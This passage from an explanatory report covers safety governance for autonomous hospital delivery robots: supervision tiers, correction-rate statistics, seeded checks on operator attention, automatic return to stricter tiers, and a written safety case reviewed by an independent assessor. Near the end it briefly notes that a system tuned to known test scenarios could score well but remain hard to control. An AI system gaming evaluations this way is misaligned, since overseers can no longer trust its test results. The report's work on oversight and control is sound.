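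The rule was designed for digital work, in which a person can correct a draft before anyone uses it. Its developers tried their quality scoring on 40 to 60 text prompts per condition, with a language model as the judge, but did not test whether the promotion rule makes good decisions. For a robot, a correction would include any time an operator stops it, slows it or rejects a movement it proposes. The hospital should also count problems it finds only when reviewing the records.

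The hospital should require an agent's correction rate to be no higher than it was three windows earlier, instead of requiring it to be lower. Under the current condition, an agent that never needs correction can never qualify, because its rate can't fall below zero.

It should also allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and operators correct three of 1,000 trips. The measured rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could be almost 0.8% at 95% confidence. To show that the true rate is below 0.5%, the hospital can accept at most one correction in 1,000 trips. A short record shows even less, even if it is clean. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* requires 20 clean deployments for coding agents, which by themselves would show only that fewer than about 14% of deployments fail.

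Each task and place needs its own evidence, but dividing the trips this way leaves little data for each combination. Three kinds of load, 12 areas and two times of day make 72 combinations. If the 5,000 daily trips are evenly spread, each combination gets about 70 a day and needs two weeks to complete a window of 1,000 trips. Comparing a window with the one three windows earlier requires at least four windows, which take about eight weeks. The hospital could combine areas with similar floors, lighting and visitors, but it should write down why it considers them similar.

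The person who approves the change should be responsible for patient safety but not for a staffing budget. That person may also know something the records can't show, for example that a ward will soon admit patients with dementia. The approval should name the task, place, hours and software version, and expire after a set period, such as six months.

### When to return to the stricter tier

A person must approve any move to a looser tier, but the affected trips should return to the stricter tier automatically after any contact between a robot and a person, a correction rate above the limit, a software update or a change to the building. After an incident, the return should apply to every robot that runs the same software on the same task, because the others may have the same fault.

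The hospital has to plan for the extra work. Its two operators can monitor only eight Tier 1 robots between them, so an update that returned all 100 robots to that tier would leave 92 unmonitored. The hospital should update no more than eight at a time and keep the rest on the old version. After a serious incident, it may have to withdraw most of the fleet, and porters would have to take over the deliveries.

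*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes four checks for an upgraded robot ability: the rest of the software can still use it, the existing rules still constrain it, it behaves at least as safely as before, and the fallback and the return to the old version still work. The new version then goes through isolated tests and silent running before it takes control, and the old version remains available at every stage. The hospital should likewise run updated software silently, even when it has passed every simulation, because real trips include situations that nobody simulated.

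Starting all the tests again after each update would be safe but impractical, because if the supplier updates the software every month, the hospital will never complete a 300-day count. The hospital can keep the evidence for parts that have not changed, such as the braking proof, provided the update doesn't affect the assumptions behind that evidence. This favours a design in which the escalation rule and the brakes stay the same for years while the planning software changes.

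Some software updates reduce human supervision, and these need the same evidence and approval as any other move to a less strict tier. Waymo made such an update when it changed its software so that cars would ask for fewer confirmations during blackouts.

### Two ways a good record can mislead

A falling correction rate, like a low number of takeovers, may mean only that people have stopped paying attention. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges this weakness and recommends monitoring reviewers with *seeded checks*, which are known errors inserted to see whether reviewers catch them. The hospital could occasionally show an operator a recorded scene in which the robot is about to do something wrong, while the real robot waits safely in a bay.

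Seeded checks also help correct the error count. Suppose operators make six corrections in 1,000 trips but catch only 30 of 50 seeded errors. They are probably catching about 60% of the real errors too, which would put the true number at about ten. This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the catch rate falls, the hospital should stop relaxing tiers until it finds out why.

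The second problem is that close supervision hides how a robot would behave alone. Suppose operators slow the robots before every blind corner. After 10,000 trips without a collision, the hospital knows that the robots and the operators are safe together, but it knows almost nothing about whether the robots would have slowed down by themselves, which is what it needs to know to decide whether to stop watching them.

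Whenever an operator intervenes, the robot can record its planned path, and developers can simulate what would have happened without the intervention. But the simulation may not predict how a startled patient would have moved. The hospital can also test robots without operator intervention in a closed corridor, with a dummy at the corner.

The last step has to be a trial of the less strict tier. A computer should select the trips at random from those that qualify, because staff would tend to choose the easy ones. At first, somebody could walk a short distance behind the robot with a stop button. This escort may affect the result, since visitors probably behave more carefully around a robot accompanied by a person. The hospital should therefore withdraw the escort gradually and keep checking the records as it does.

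### The written safety case

All of this evidence belongs in a safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The safety case should begin by stating the tasks, places, software versions and number of robots it covers. For each claim, it should then give the evidence and the conditions under which the claim no longer holds. The entries in the table are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | When the claim lapses |
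|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before hitting a stationary obstacle at least 15 cm high | Braking proof; tests of the scanner, brakes and delay | Braking is weaker than assumed, or the hospital changes the scanner |
| The rule misses fewer than 1% of cases that need a person | At least 300 independent cases without a miss, from the routes in use | The planning software changes, or a new wing opens |
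| Operators answer within 60 seconds, even in a power cut | Unannounced trials with grouped calls and ten robots that need individual answers | The fleet grows, or the number of trained staff falls |
| A robot that gets no answer stops in a permitted place | Model checking with fixed time limits; trials with full waiting bays | The layout of the corridors or bays changes |
| Linen trips in the basement can start in Tier 0 | Four windows of 1,000 trips; results of seeded checks; a trial without an escort | A robot touches someone, corrections exceed the limit, or the approval expires |

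The safety case should also include the failed tests and the thresholds the developers rejected. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the chosen threshold is sound or passed by chance because the developers tried 50. The safety case should list the hazards for which the evidence is weak, such as a child who runs into the robot's path or a patient who falls against it after it has stopped. The hospital can then decide whether to accept those risks or keep the robots off certain wards.

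The manufacturer knows the software best, so it should write most of the technical argument, and the hospital should add details of its routes, patients and staffing. Neither should make the final decision on whether the case is good enough, because both save money when there is less supervision. An independent assessor should examine the original logs as well as the summaries and test the robots on the wards where they will work.

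The assessor should keep some test scenarios secret so that it is harder for developers to tune a system to the test. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin and colleagues warn that a system tuned this way could score well but remain hard to control in practice. The hospital or a regulator should choose the assessor, since a manufacturer could pick a lenient one.

Nurses, porters and control room staff should review the parts of the rule that depend on them. A night nurse who is alone with 30 patients will know whether somebody can realistically reach any robot within three minutes, whereas an assessor may accept that claim after watching an afternoon trial.
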